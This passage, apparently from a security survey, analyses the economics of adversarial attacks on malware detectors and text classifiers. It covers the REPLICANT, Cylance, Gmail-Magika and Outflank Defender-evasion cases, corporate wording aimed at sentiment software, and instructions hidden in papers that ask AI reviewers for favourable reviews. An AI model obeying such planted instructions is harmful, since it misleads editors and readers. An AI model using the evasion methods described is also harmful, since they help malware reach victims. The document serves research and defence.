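*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos et al., 2026) applied the idea to Android. At each step, its program either makes one more change to the malware or submits it to the detector, which returns only "benign" or "malicious". The program loses 1 point for each change and 1 point for each detection. A successful evasion earns as many points as the maximum number of steps allowed. With a maximum of 50 steps, a success after six changes and two detections would earn 50 − 6 − 2 = 42 points. The program therefore learns to use few changes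 and queries. It is trained against a substitute detector and then run against the real target.

The tests covered seven types of detector, three sets of features and two training years, which makes 42 versions. Each version served as both substitute and target, giving 1,764 pairs. The targets always had different training data from the substitutes. The table gives the average share of malware that got past the target within 20 queries.

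| Attack | Substitute and target of the same type | All 1,764 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 96.6% | 78.8% |
| Transplant attack by Pierazzi and colleagues | 77.7% | 65.2% |
| AdvDroidZero | 61.5% | 61.5% |
| EvadeDroid | 69.7% | 56.6% |
| Random choices | 62.6% | 59.4% |

McFadden and colleagues gave every attack the same stock of code to insert, so the differences in results come from how the attacks choose from it. The last row shows perhaps the most surprising result: a program that picked at random from this stock did about as well as two of the published attacks. Those attacks use the detector's score to choose code, but in this test they had only the substitute's score, which became less helpful as the two detectors diverged. Much of the danger seems to come from simply having a stock of benign code that can be added to malware.

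Using the learned policy during the attack also worked better than reusing the files it had produced. Of the evasive files the researchers prepared against the substitute, 43.3% got past the target, compared with 78.8% when the policy chose changes during the attack. Part of the difference arises because the policy can try again after a detection, while each prepared file gets one attempt. Even so, the policy overtook the prepared files within three queries on average.

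These results come from feature space. McFadden and colleagues worked out in advance which features each piece of code would add, then made those changes to the lists of numbers that represent the apps. Because the pieces came from earlier transplant research, the researchers reasoned that each step corresponds to a real change in an app. They don't report running the altered apps in their main experiments.

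In the phone tests by Scano and colleagues, transplants added several times as many features as predicted for the original attack, so a calculation from known effects may get the final score wrong. About a third of the apps also changed their behaviour, even after repairs. If REPLICANT's apps broke at the rate implied by the 32-of-50 result, its 78.8% would fall to about 50%. This is only a rough illustration because the code and the number of insertions differ. The comparison between attacks is more reliable because they all used the same code and calculation.

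### Whether an evading version always exists

Success rates near 100% can suggest that any malware could evade any detector with enough effort. Rullo argues that nothing guarantees this. Let m be a malicious file, V(m) the set of all its versions that still work, and D a detector that outputs 1 for malware and 0 for benign files. The versions that evade the detector are

$$E(m,D)=\{\,m'\in V(m) : D(m')=0\,\}$$

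A detector may label every working version of a file as malware, in which case no attack can succeed. Even if some working version would evade the detector, finding it may take more attempts than any limit fixed beforehand, so no method can guarantee success for every file and every detector.

The argument is valid but establishes very little about detectors that people use. A detector could leave the set empty by calling every file malware, but it would be useless. To leave the set empty and still be useful, it would have to recognise the malicious function in every possible form, including complete rewrites, while letting ordinary programs through. Rullo doesn't show that any real detector does this.

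The experiment doesn't show that any file lacks an evading version. The 11 attacks combined found none for only 1.7% of the files, and they may have missed some, since each attack had a limited number of rounds and could make only certain changes. They did find evading versions of the other 98.3%, which is more worrying for a defender, but nobody ran those versions to check that they still worked. That figure also depends on having several attacks available, since all but one of them failed on at least 44% of the files.

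The argument becomes more useful if the set contains only the versions that a particular attack can reach. In a related result, Pierazzi and colleagues proved that if no permitted change to the list of features would make the detector classify the file as benign, then no program built within the same limits will evade it. An attacker can therefore rule out hopeless cases by calculating with the features before changing any code. Finding a feature change that fools the detector does not guarantee evasion, because there may be no program with those features. It would guarantee evasion only if the attacker could set every feature to any permitted value without side effects.

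In a monotonic classifier, adding a feature can raise the malware score but never lower it. An attacker therefore can't evade the classifier just by adding benign code to malware it already catches, as the transplant attack does. DroidBreaker can also hide features, so it might still evade the classifier.

### What remains of the objection

Attacks on malware detectors can produce working programs, as shown by the 46 DroidBreaker apps that kept their recorded behaviour on a phone. Some commercial scanners also missed altered apps that they had caught before. Particular success rates are still open to question. When researchers report only the detector's answer, their figure is an upper limit on an attacker's actual success rate, and for AdvDroidZero the true rate may be little more than half the reported one.

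Even in the phone tests, four minutes of matching calls don't prove that a banking trojan can still steal a password, particularly if it waits for the victim to open a certain app. An attacker who wanted to use the malware would test for that. They would also need only a few working files and could discard the rest, so a high breakage rate may be more of a nuisance than an obstacle.

A more lasting limit is that all the attacks in these experiments target static detection. Scano and colleagues leave attacks on detectors that monitor running programs for future work.

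## Who gains from changing a sentiment score

An attacker has an obvious use for a malicious file that has been altered to evade detection and still works. Attacks on film review classifiers produce a text that people read as negative and a model scores as positive. Few people need such a text, because anyone who wants a positive score can write a positive review.

Gilmer and colleagues suggest checking whether attackers could reach their goal more easily without making the model err. If they could, the attack may not capture what matters for that system's security. One example is a proposal to alter a number plate subtly so that traffic cameras misread it. People can review the photos, so a driver would do better with a spray or cover that also defeats human reviewers. For text, it helps to ask who gains, what text they control, who else reads it, and whether a simpler method would work.

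A sentiment attack makes sense only if the writer needs people to read the text one way and a model to classify it another way, which rules out most cases. If a website automatically hid negative reviews, a dissatisfied customer might want to warn other people in words that the filter scored as positive, although sarcasm could do that without any computation. The film reviews that Papernot and colleagues used as a stand-in for intelligence reports have the same weakness.

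The writers with the best reasons to address people and models differently are companies that have to report bad news, authors whose papers go to both human and AI reviewers, and people who send abuse.

### Company filings and earnings calls

Companies listed in the United States have to file regular reports, and investors use software to score the tone of these reports. A better score may support the share price, so managers of a company with poor results have a reason to choose wording that scores well. They can't simply write a glowing report, because misleading investors can lead to lawsuits.

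The simplest scoring method divides the number of negative words by the total number of words. For years, researchers took the negative words from a general-purpose Harvard dictionary. Loughran and McDonald (2009), in *When is a Liability not a Liability?*, found that almost three-quarters of the dictionary's negative words, including "liability", usually aren't negative in finance. They compiled a finance list, which was published in a journal in 2011 and became a standard tool. It has around 2,300 negative words, according to Quartz's *A 2011 finance dictionary is reshaping the words companies use*.

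A writer can attack this method without using a gradient. The word list is public and every word on it counts the same, so replacing a listed word with an unlisted synonym lowers the score. This resembles the synonym attacks on film reviews, except that the writer can choose the synonyms while writing the first draft.

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, looked for signs that companies were doing this, starting with download records from the US regulator's website. They counted an internet address as a machine if it downloaded filings from more than 50 companies in a day, and they added the requests that the records attributed to web crawlers. They used downloads of a company's filings over the previous four quarters to estimate how many machine readers its new filing was likely to have. According to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial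 Intelligence* (2020), machine downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016, or from 39% to 78% of all downloads.

A machine can download a filing without anyone analysing it, so Cao and colleagues also used two indirect measures. The table shows how each relates to machine readability, which is how easily software can extract a filing's tables and numbers. The last column gives the increase in readability, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the measure.

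| Measure of machine readership | What it records | Increase in readability |
|---|---|---|
| Machine downloads | Automated downloads of the company's earlier filings | 0.18 to 0.24 |
| AI ownership | Share of the company's stock held by investment firms that had advertised AI jobs | 0.04 |
| AI talent supply | Share of people with computing degrees in the states where the company's investors have their headquarters | 0.12 |

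Ordinary downloads had no such relationship with readability. These changes are harmless, since clear tables don't make anyone's software err.

Tone is a different matter. Cao and colleagues estimated

$$N = \beta_1 (M \times Post) + \beta_2 M + \delta O + \gamma C + \alpha_{company} + \alpha_{year} + \varepsilon$$

where N is the percentage of negative words in a filing, M is the logarithm of expected machine downloads, O is the same for other downloads, and C stands for controls such as the company's size. Post is 1 for filings from 2012 onwards and 0 for those up to 2010, and the researchers left out 2011. The α terms absorb lasting differences between companies and changes that affected all of them in a given year, and ε is whatever remains unexplained. The important number is β₁, which shows how the link between machine readers and negative words changed after the finance list came out.

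After 2011, an increase of one standard deviation in machine downloads (nearly sixfold) was associated with an extra drop of 0.09 to 0.11 percentage points in the share of negative words from the finance list, or about 5% of the average share. In a 40,000-word report, that is about 40 of some 800 negative words. Words from the Harvard list showed no such drop and became slightly more common in one version of the analysis, which could mean that writers were swapping listed words for synonyms.

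Cao and colleagues also compared how often filings used words on the finance list but not the Harvard one in 2004–2010 and in 2012–2016. The words with the largest percentage drops, between 10% and 35%, included "restatement", "misstatement", "declined", "late" and "alleged". This comparison covers filings in general, so it doesn't show that companies with many machine readers avoided these words more than other companies did.

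### How far the study shows intent

The timing is the best evidence that companies were responding to the finance list. Until 2011, companies with many machine readers and companies with few followed similar trends in their use of the finance list's words relative to the Harvard list's. The two groups then diverged. A general wish to sound cheerful would presumably have affected their use of words from both lists.

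The date is an imprecise cutoff, however, because Loughran and McDonald had already posted their paper online in 2009. The economy was also recovering from the financial crisis, so companies may have had fewer restatements and restructurings to report. Cao and colleagues still found the result after controlling for restatements, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives.

The pattern also fits companies' incentives. In the paper's model, a company gains from a higher share price, but an inflated tone brings reputational and legal risk. Negative words fell more among companies about to raise a lot of money, and less in industries with a high risk of litigation.

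These statistical patterns in finished documents can't show why someone chose a word, but there is direct evidence that some people write with machines in mind. Luke Ellis, chief executive of the investment company Man Group, took coaching to avoid phrases that algorithms might pick up. In *How to Write When a Machine is Listening*, the communications consultancy FGS Global advises companies to keep good and bad news out of the same sentence, and criticises Elon Musk for combining "supply chain hell" with praise for Tesla's supply chain team. This doesn't establish that they want to mislead the machines, since a simple program might misread a mixed sentence as worse than it is.

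It is also unclear how much companies gain. The first profitable trade after a filing's release came 13 to 22 seconds sooner when machine downloads were one standard deviation higher. Some software therefore probably trades before anyone has read the report, but if human readers correct the price later that day, the change is little use to a company raising money over several months. Cao and colleagues found that the finance list's score predicted share returns less well after 2011, which would happen if companies had learned to game it. But predictors based on public information often weaken after researchers publish them, even if no one games them.

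A filing is an adversarial example, in the broad sense, if its writer chose the words to make the software err. Some of these filings probably qualify, but the study can't show which ones. It also measures a small shift across thousands of documents, whereas laboratory attacks are measured by how many labels they change.

### Writing for language models

Investors have since moved towards large language models, which are harder to game with a list of words. *Execs can game sentiment engines, but can they fool LLMs?*, an article from the trade publication Risk.net, describes this move as a response to executives who changed their language to suit the earlier software. Ao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) at the data company S&P Global found in *Familiar Signal, New Context* that signals a language model extracted from earnings calls correlated significantly with the older word-list signals. But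 agreement on ordinary transcripts doesn't show how a language model would score a transcript whose writer had avoided the listed words.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether companies adapted to BERT, a model that takes account of how the words in a sentence fit together. After BERT's release in 2018, companies whose investors had more AI expertise reduced the share of sentences that BERT classified as negative, relative to other companies. The data ended in 2019 and the researchers excluded 2018, so the period after the release covered only one year.

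Keren Bar-Hava of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem had ChatGPT and Gemini score 80 management discussions from the annual reports of 20 large US companies. *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) reports that scores for writing that suits machines rose steadily from 2021 to 2024. Scores for manipulative tone were higher at companies with weak finances, and by 2024 more than 60% of companies scored high on both measures.

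The sample is small, and the second result follows partly from how the measure is defined. The measure counts upbeat language despite poor finances as a warning sign, so a company with good finances can't trigger that warning. The two models mostly agreed, but they had the same instructions and may make the same mistakes.

Any recent change in tone could also be due to AI, which now drafts much of the text. Esade's *When AI writes risk* reports a 38% rise in AI-generated sentences in US companies' risk disclosures after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Bar-Hava counts features such as an impersonal and consistent tone as signs of writing for machines, but AI drafting could equally produce them. *Will AI make corporate communication sound the same?* (Ammann, 2026) describes research in which companies' prepared presentations on earnings calls were strongly similar, while their live answers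 to questions remained distinct.

AI drafting could make reports more positive without anyone trying to fool a model. *More Than Human*, a study of earnings calls from 2015 to 2024, found that AI-generated language was more positive than the rest. But managers with stronger incentives to distort investors' views used less of it, though one would expect them to use more if it were mainly a tool for deception.

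Companies can also leave out anything they don't have to disclose, which is simpler than wording it carefully. Bertomeu, in *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing*, predicts that companies will do this more as investors rely on AI. Language models sometimes invent information, which makes a company's silence less noticeable.

Companies now sell advice on writing for language models. One of them, DFIN, published *Tailoring Shareholder Materials for AI and Large Language Models* in 2026. Much of this advice is probably more about formatting tables clearly than hiding bad news, but it shows that companies expect these models to read what they publish.

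### Fake product reviews

A seller who pays for fake reviews also has a financial incentive to seek a better score, but needs to persuade shoppers too. An ordinary glowing review does both. On many sites the reviewer picks the star rating, so no model has to infer it from the text.

The number of fake reviews matters more to a seller than their wording. If a product has 200 ratings that average 3.5 stars, one more five-star rating raises the average to about 3.51, however well the review is written, while 100 more raise it to 4.0. The seller's main obstacle is therefore any system that looks for fake reviews, which may rely heavily on accounts and timing, as the first three layers of Facebook's spam defences do. Wording could still matter if the fakes resembled one another too closely, but the seller would then have to evade a classifier that labels reviews as real or fake, and a sentiment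 classifier would hardly matter.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Researchers submitting papers have a clearer reason to write separate text for people and models. They want a favourable review, they control the manuscript, and they can't be sure whether a person or an AI will assess it. In July 2025 *Nikkei Asia* reported that some had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in papers on the preprint server arXiv, using white text or tiny fonts. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 such papers. Ten contained a request for a positive review, three contained a request to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained instructions on which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention.

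Papers with hidden text are adversarial examples in the broad sense, since the text is meant to make a model judge the paper more favourably than it might deserve. Hiding the text also avoids a problem that limits synonym attacks, which change the words that human readers see. Some malware contains text for AI analysts in much the same way.

Some authors defended the instructions as a trap for reviewers who break rules against using AI. Lin finds this hard to believe, because a fair trap would ask for something that doesn't benefit the author, such as a review of a different paper, but all 18 asked for favourable treatment. The near-identical wording does suggest that many authors copied the idea without much calculation. The total of 18 is a minimum, because an author could hide an instruction in a submission and remove it before making the paper public.

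The instructions work only if a reviewer uses AI, but reviewers use it often enough to provide a motive. Lin cites an estimate that AI had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the sentences in reviews for AI conferences after ChatGPT's release.

How well hidden instructions work depends on the model and on what the reviewer asks it to do. In one study that Lin cites, inserted text raised scores from 5.34 to 7.99. But when Lin explicitly asked a model for criticism, hidden instructions made no difference. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a simple test of an instruction from a real preprint. The model mentioned weaknesses despite being told not to, and it rated the paper very highly with or without the hidden text. A later survey, *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), reports that some models remain highly vulnerable while others are considerably more resistant.

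The same survey describes a simpler method, which is to rewrite a paper without changing its science. In one study, this raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. The best results for hidden text were larger, though the studies may not be comparable. Rewriting is also much less risky. A journal can detect hidden text by comparing the words in the file with the words visible in an image of the page, but this check doesn't detect rewriting.

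### Misspellings in spam and abuse

Spam and abuse filters have known adversaries. Gilmer and colleagues cite work by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley as a model for the field. Sculley and colleagues found that spammers often misspelled typical spam words on purpose, and they designed a classifier to withstand this. The classifier still made mistakes, but it addressed a tactic attackers were using at the time.

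A spam filter that gives each known word a weight may count "lottery" heavily towards spam, but "l0ttery", with a zero, is a new word with no weight. One general remedy is to have the filter look at short runs of characters. "Lottery" contains five runs of three letters: lot, ott, tte, ter and ery. The misspelled version keeps the last three, so the filter still has much of the evidence. A spammer can respond by misspelling more of the word, but only as long as customers can still read it.

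Spammers have a clear motive to evade filters because they profit from each sale. They can do it simply by misspelling words or, as they did later, by sending pictures of text. Recipients tolerate odd spelling, so spammers don't need the subtlety that synonym attacks aim for.

Abuse written to evade a filter is the closest real counterpart to a negative review that scores as positive. The sender wants the victim to feel the hostility without the filter detecting it, so a friendlier message would defeat the purpose. Crude changes can be enough, as Chen and colleagues showed with misspelled abuse.

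Someone who wants to post objectionable material, and doesn't mind which, has even more freedom and can keep trying different messages. Platforms can limit this in ways that film-review experiments leave out. Gilmer and colleagues note that a site might ban a user after the first attempt to upload prohibited material, leaving the attacker few chances to query the model. Users can also report what the filter misses, though the victim may have read it by then.

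### Sentiment as a stand-in for security tasks

Attacks on film-review classifiers resemble attempts to evade abuse filters in one way, because the text must keep its meaning for people while the model's answer changes. Researchers can use film reviews to study how models respond to unfamiliar words or spellings, but the reviews are a poor substitute for the rest of the problem. Sentiment experiments usually count errors in both directions, but a person who sends abuse has no reason to make a friendly message look hostile. The experiments also tend to penalise obvious changes that real attackers can make.

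Robustness on film reviews can be misleading for the same reasons. A classifier might learn to handle every close synonym of "terrible" and still miss an insult spelled with a zero in place of an "o". A more informative test of an abuse filter would use messages that people wrote to get past it, with human readers confirming that the messages are still abusive.

Company reports need a different experiment, even though investors' software does measure sentiment in them. A realistic test would give writers a fixed set of bad results they must disclose and let them draft the report from scratch. Researchers could then compare the model's score with the judgement of informed readers. They would also need to record small changes in the score, because an investor's program may combine it with other signals and trade on a shift far too small to turn "negative" into "positive".

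## Whether an adversarial example is ever the cheapest way past a detector in use

Malware authors have a clear reason to mislead a model, unlike most people who might want to change a sentiment score. But they also have other ways to get a file past the model.

The usual alternatives to an adversarial example are to pack the program (compress or encrypt its contents until it runs), change the source code and rebuild it, or pay someone else to disguise it. According to Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, real attackers more often change the source code or compiler settings than edit a finished file. Researchers who attack detectors usually report their effort in days, queries or computing time, and seldom compare it with the price of hiring someone to disguise the program.

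In the broad sense, malware that someone packs in order to mislead a learned detector is already an adversarial example. The useful comparison is therefore between general disguises, which anyone can apply without studying the detector, and attacks that exploit a weakness of one particular model. A simple formula shows what the choice depends on:

$$C = \frac{F}{n} + \frac{v}{p}$$

The average cost of one file that gets through is C = F/n + v/p, where F is the one-off cost of developing the method, n is the number of files that get through before the vendor fixes the weakness, v is the cost of making and testing one candidate, and p is the share of candidates that succeed. Suppose a method costs $1,000 to develop and $1 per attempt, and works half the time. If it gets ten files through, each costs $102. If it gets a thousand through, each costs $3. With a packer that somebody else wrote,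 F is close to zero, so an attack on a particular model has to offset its development cost by succeeding more often or by getting many files through before the fix.

### What ordinary disguises achieve

*Machine learning evasion contest*, by the antivirus testing company MRG Effitas, calls packers the number one way to evade static signatures, the byte patterns that identify known malware. Most antivirus products can unpack common formats, but a slight change to the packer is enough to break the unpacking.

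CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) contains the most direct comparison of ordinary and adversarial methods. After the malware contest, one of its organisers took ten of the malicious programs and uploaded several versions of each to VirusTotal.

| Version of the ten programs | Average share of products that flagged it |
|---|---|
| Original | 79% |
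| With sections of meaningless data added | 65% |
| Altered by the contest's winners | 62% |
| Inside a self-extracting archive made with WinRAR | 53% |

The archive took the least skill and did best. But the sample is tiny, and the winners designed their versions to fool the contest's detectors, not these products. A product on the victim's computer would also get another chance to catch the program when the archive unpacked it.

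Packing malware can make learned detectors more likely to catch it. In *All You Need to Know to Win a Cybersecurity Adversarial Machine Learning Competition*, Ceschin and Botacin (2021) applied UPX, a common packer, to malware that was not already packed. The share caught by a detector built from decision trees rose from 67% to 88%. When MRG Effitas packed the Windows calculator, at least one learned detector flagged it. These models evidently treat packing itself as a sign of malware.

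ESET's *Evading machine learning detection in a cyber-secure world* points out that the installers of legitimate programs often use self-extracting archives, so a detector that flagged all such archives would raise too many false alarms. This may be why the WinRAR version did so well.

### The malware contests of 2019 to 2021

The contest behind those ten programs included a malware track three times. Each year, entrants got 50 malicious Windows programs to alter and scored a point for each detector a program evaded, if the altered program still behaved like the original in a sandbox.

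| Year | Access to the detectors | Detectors | People registered | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | White-box | 3 | About 70 | 150 of 150 |
| 2020 | One public model, two black boxes | 3 | About 60 | 150 of 150 |
| 2021 | Black-box, except for entrants' own models | 6 | More than 120 | 196 of 300 |

Gradient methods had their best chance in the 2019 contest, because entrants had all the parameters and two of the three targets were neural networks, MalConv and a variant of it. But the main approaches MRG Effitas lists were appending data to the file, adding sections (preferably from benign programs) and packing, none of which needs a gradient. William Fleshman won by reaching full marks a few hours before another entrant did. Jakub Debski of the antivirus company ESET scored 133 with a customised packer, a changed entry in the file's header and some benign-looking text.

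The targets were also easier to evade than a commercial product. Elastic, which had taken over one of the sponsors, describes them as unfit for production. The organisers had set the thresholds low enough to catch all 50 programs, and at those settings the two neural networks wrongly flagged more than half of all clean files.

In 2020 the winners could no longer inspect every model. *No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2020) describes how they took on the three detectors one at a time. Embedding the malware in another program got past only the first. The second relied on the list of Windows functions that a program imports, so they added unused imports to the outer program to make it resemble the Windows calculator. They suspected that the third was recognising the embedded malware, and a simple encoding of its bytes was enough to hide it. This took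 741 scans for 150 evasions, or about five scans each. The runner-up's account, Embrace The Red's *Participating in the Microsoft Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition*, describes getting past some models by adding digital signatures.

The organisers at first named a different winner because, for the last five days of the contest, a fault in their system had accepted altered programs even if they crashed. That entrant lost first place once the organisers corrected the fault. Scoring programs only on whether they evaded the detectors would have rewarded malware that no longer worked.

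Nobody got full marks in 2021, when there were twice as many detectors and a new rule banned programs that save the hidden malware to disk. Ceschin and Botacin won again, using 600 scans to get 196 evasions. The second-placed entrant needed 3,004 scans for 167, and the third needed 55,701 for 114. Microsoft, a sponsor, had tried to encourage automated attacks. Its announcement, *Attack AI systems in Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2021), offered a bonus prize for entries built on Counterfit, the company's free tool for testing the security of machine-learning models.

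Expertise mattered more than computation here, as it did in the anti-phishing contest of the same year. However, the winners had built the best of the six detectors, and CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) attributes part of their success to how well they knew it. Their low scan counts also don't account for what they had learned in earlier contests and in years of analysing malware. Someone without that background would face a much larger F, although the winners have since published their code.

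### The Cylance bypass

Cylance sold an antivirus product that relied heavily on a neural network. In July 2019, two researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber found a way to make it accept most malware. They describe the work in *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), where they admit they are not AI experts.

The researchers chose Cylance partly because it was easy to obtain. Its logs showed the score it gave each file, from −1,000 for the most malicious to 1,000 for the most benign. The researchers also worked out how to run the scoring code themselves. The code converted each file into 7,000 features, many of which depended on the text strings in the file. They also found that a short list of program families, including a popular online game, received special treatment, presumably because the model had wrongly flagged them.

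This led the researchers to suspect that if Cylance had retrained its model to accept the game, the model might have learned to treat the game's text as strong evidence that a file was benign. Without using a gradient, they bought the game, extracted its text and added it to the end of a malicious file. The score of a slightly modified copy of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords, rose from −852 to 999. This also worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019. In a larger test with 384 malicious files, 88.54% passed as benign when the researchers added the text more than once.

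In SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, a Skylight Cyber researcher said that the analysis, the attack and the blog post together took about a week. After that, each new file took almost no work, because the same text worked on most of them. The firm had always been able to get a particular file past a particular product, but each case took time and expertise, and packers often caused compatibility problems. For someone with many malicious files and victims who used Cylance, this attack plausibly took less work than the ordinary alternatives.

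The attack worked so well because Cylance had few other defenses against it. The Skylight researchers ran some of their altered files on machines protected by Cylance, and no other part of the product stopped them. MRG Effitas found that adding data to the end of a file rarely confuses traditional antivirus software, since the pattern that identifies the malware is still there. One of the researchers said that products from Symantec and Trend Micro didn't rely on AI enough to be at risk.

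The other limit was time. Skylight Cyber published on 18 July without warning Cylance, and Cylance announced a fix three days later. The fix added checks for feature tampering and a model that could detect when a few features carried too much weight, and it removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. On 7 September the researchers reported that the attack still worked on the home edition, but they could not check the business edition.

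Cylance denied that the bypass was universal. Its own tests produced a working bypass for 50% of files, compared with roughly 85% in reports from outside the company, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, thought the bypass took little effort at either rate. It expected the fix to stop this particular text and make similar attacks harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering".

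### Misrouting an attachment in Gmail

Neither the contests nor the Cylance bypass shows an attacker who was better off using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger candidate for such a case. In it, researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, including Nicholas Carlini, attacked Gmail's malware scanning with the Gmail team's permission.

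Gmail first compares an attachment with signatures of known malware. If nothing matches, it identifies the file's type and passes the file to a scanner made for that type, because running every scanner on every attachment would be too slow and expensive. One of the programs it uses to identify types is Magika, a neural network that reads only 1,536 bytes of each file (the first 512, 512 from the middle and the last 512) and outputs a probability for each of 113 types.

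If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for a Windows program, Gmail may send the file to a scanner that isn't designed to recognise malicious PDFs. The attacker then doesn't have to fool the PDF scanner, which is normally the hardest part.

Google had released Magika as open-source software, including its parameters. Nasr and colleagues guessed that Gmail used the same version, and confirmed it by sending files through Gmail and comparing the results. Anyone who downloaded the public model therefore had white-box access to part of a closed commercial system. Raff and colleagues had assumed that an attacker with such complete knowledge had probably already broken into the company, but no break-in was needed here because Google had published the model.

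The attack adapts an earlier gradient method for attacking language models. In each round, it uses the gradient to find the bytes that most affect Magika's output, tries other values for them, and keeps the change that moves that output furthest from the correct file type.

The researchers first ignored whether the altered files would still open. By changing 5 bytes per file, they fooled Magika on 90% of 1,130 files, ten of each type. They then repeated the attack on seven common formats (PDF, ZIP, Word, Excel, PNG images, JavaScript and Linux programs), changing only bytes that don't affect how a file works, such as those in comments. They fooled Magika on 90% of these files by changing at most 13 bytes, and on all of them with no limit. At ten files per format, the second test presumably covered only about 70 files.

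Both figures measure how often Magika misidentified a file's type, not how often malware reached an inbox. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the number of changed bytes is also a poor measure of the attacker's effort.

To test the whole system, they sent one malicious PDF from one Gmail account to another that they controlled. Gmail delivered it, but the attack had needed more than the gradient:

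- They chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed, to avoid a match with known signatures.
- They altered the file further to mislead traditional tools that identify file types.
- They removed the ".pdf" from its name, because Gmail appeared to send any file with that ending to the PDF scanner, whatever Magika's answer.

The last step leaves the file without an extension, so the victim's computer may be unable to open it. The researchers' PDF opened correctly on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux. On other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the victim to rename the file.

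Nasr and colleagues say that Gmail would have caught the file without the adversarial changes. They don't report a result for the same PDF with its extension removed and its bytes unaltered, so it is hard to tell how much the gradient-based changes contributed here. An attacker who already has a PDF that most scanners miss has achieved much of the evasion by ordinary means.

Even so, the choice of target makes the economic argument stronger than in most adversarial research. Disguising malware from a specialised scanner normally takes laborious work on each file, whereas misrouting it takes an automated search against a free model, which the attacker can run without querying Gmail. This advantage depended heavily on access to the target model. When the researchers attacked a separately trained copy of Magika instead, changing 10 bytes fooled the target only 35% of the time, although training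 more copies raised the rate. Google has since changed the production model and added a defence, so the published attack no longer works.

### A language model trained against Microsoft Defender

The Gmail attack altered a finished file. Outflank, a security company that clients hire to test their defences, instead automated the older practice of building new malware until something gets through. Outflank's *Training Specialist Models* (2025) describes a language model that writes loaders, small programs that start another, hidden piece of code. The loaders were meant to get past Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a security product for business computers.

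Outflank began with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a free model with seven billion parameters. Kyle Avery, who led the work, first trained it on about 53,000 programming examples, leaving out the few sample loaders that already evaded Defender. The model then learned by trial and error. It wrote a loader, and an automated system checked whether the code compiled and whether the loader worked on a machine without security software. If the loader passed both checks, the system ran it on a machine with Defender and gave a higher reward for fewer and less serious alerts. Because the loader had to work first, the model could not earn the reward for evasion with a harmless program.

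The trained model produced a working loader that set off no alerts in just over 8% of attempts. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender* (2025), Avery told the news site Dark Reading that an Anthropic model did this less than 1% of the time and a DeepSeek model less than 0.5%. Both were general models available in mid-2025, so the gap may differ for current ones.

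Evasion experiments rarely come with prices, but Avery (2025), in slides with the same title as the article, puts the computing cost at $250 for the first stage of training and $1,100 for the second. Tom's Hardware gives a total of about $1,500 and three months of work, and the three months are clearly the larger expense. The $1,350 of computing would add $135 to the cost of each successful loader if the model produced ten before Microsoft reacted, and $1.35 if it produced a thousand.

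Writing one loader costs a fraction of a cent, but at a success rate of 8% the attacker needs about 12 or 13 candidates for each success, and has to find out which one works. Testing a candidate against Defender took Outflank several minutes on a new virtual machine. Trying several solutions to the same task helps. If attempts succeeded independently, eight of them would include at least one success about 49% of the time:

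$$1-(1-0.08)^8 \approx 0.49$$

The true figure may be lower, because a model that fails at a task once is more likely to fail at it again. Outflank reports a substantial improvement with eight attempts.

This case goes beyond static detection, since Defender could also observe what the loader did. But a loader counted as working if it contacted its operator's server, so the results don't cover what an intruder would do next. Avery also didn't need to know how Defender works, because the gradients used in training were those of the language model, and Defender supplied only alerts. Some of the loaders may have fooled a learned model inside Defender and others may have avoided hand-written rules, but a lack of alerts doesn't show which.

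Avery wrote none of the loaders by hand, and argues that anyone could now train a model to evade a product without knowing how to evade it themselves. Outflank also released the trained model, which saves everyone else the work of developing one. But the release also lets Microsoft easily collect samples of what the model writes. Konstantin Berlin's bet that Sophos could block most published attacks within hours applies here too.

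### Finding the bytes that trigger an antivirus product

Many studies of commercial antivirus software assume that an attack on a learned detector will also work on commercial products, and sometimes it does. In *Malware Makeover*, Lucas, Sharif and colleagues (2019) changed the bytes of working programs and often achieved success rates near 100% against three neural networks. The same attack fooled some commercial products, in certain cases 85% of the time.

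*Breaking the Black Box* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) suggests why such attacks often do worse. The researchers examined 11 antivirus products, including Windows Defender, Kaspersky and the open-source ClamAV, using only the answer "malicious" or "benign". They took malware that a product detected, blanked out part of the file and checked whether the product still flagged it. By repeating this with smaller and smaller parts, they found the bytes that the detection depended on. For 93% of the files, there were fewer than 20 such bytes.

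ClamAV's signatures are public, so the researchers could check the method against them. They located the relevant signature in 96.64% of the files, and in 97.39% of those files it overlapped with the bytes they had found.

Attacks that only add benign material are weak because a signature still matches if its bytes remain in the file, even if the additions change a learned model's score. Yang and colleagues tested two published methods against the products. GAMMA, which adds benign content, evaded them 9.43% of the time on average, and MalGuise, which rewrites parts of a program without changing its function, evaded them 20.87% of the time.

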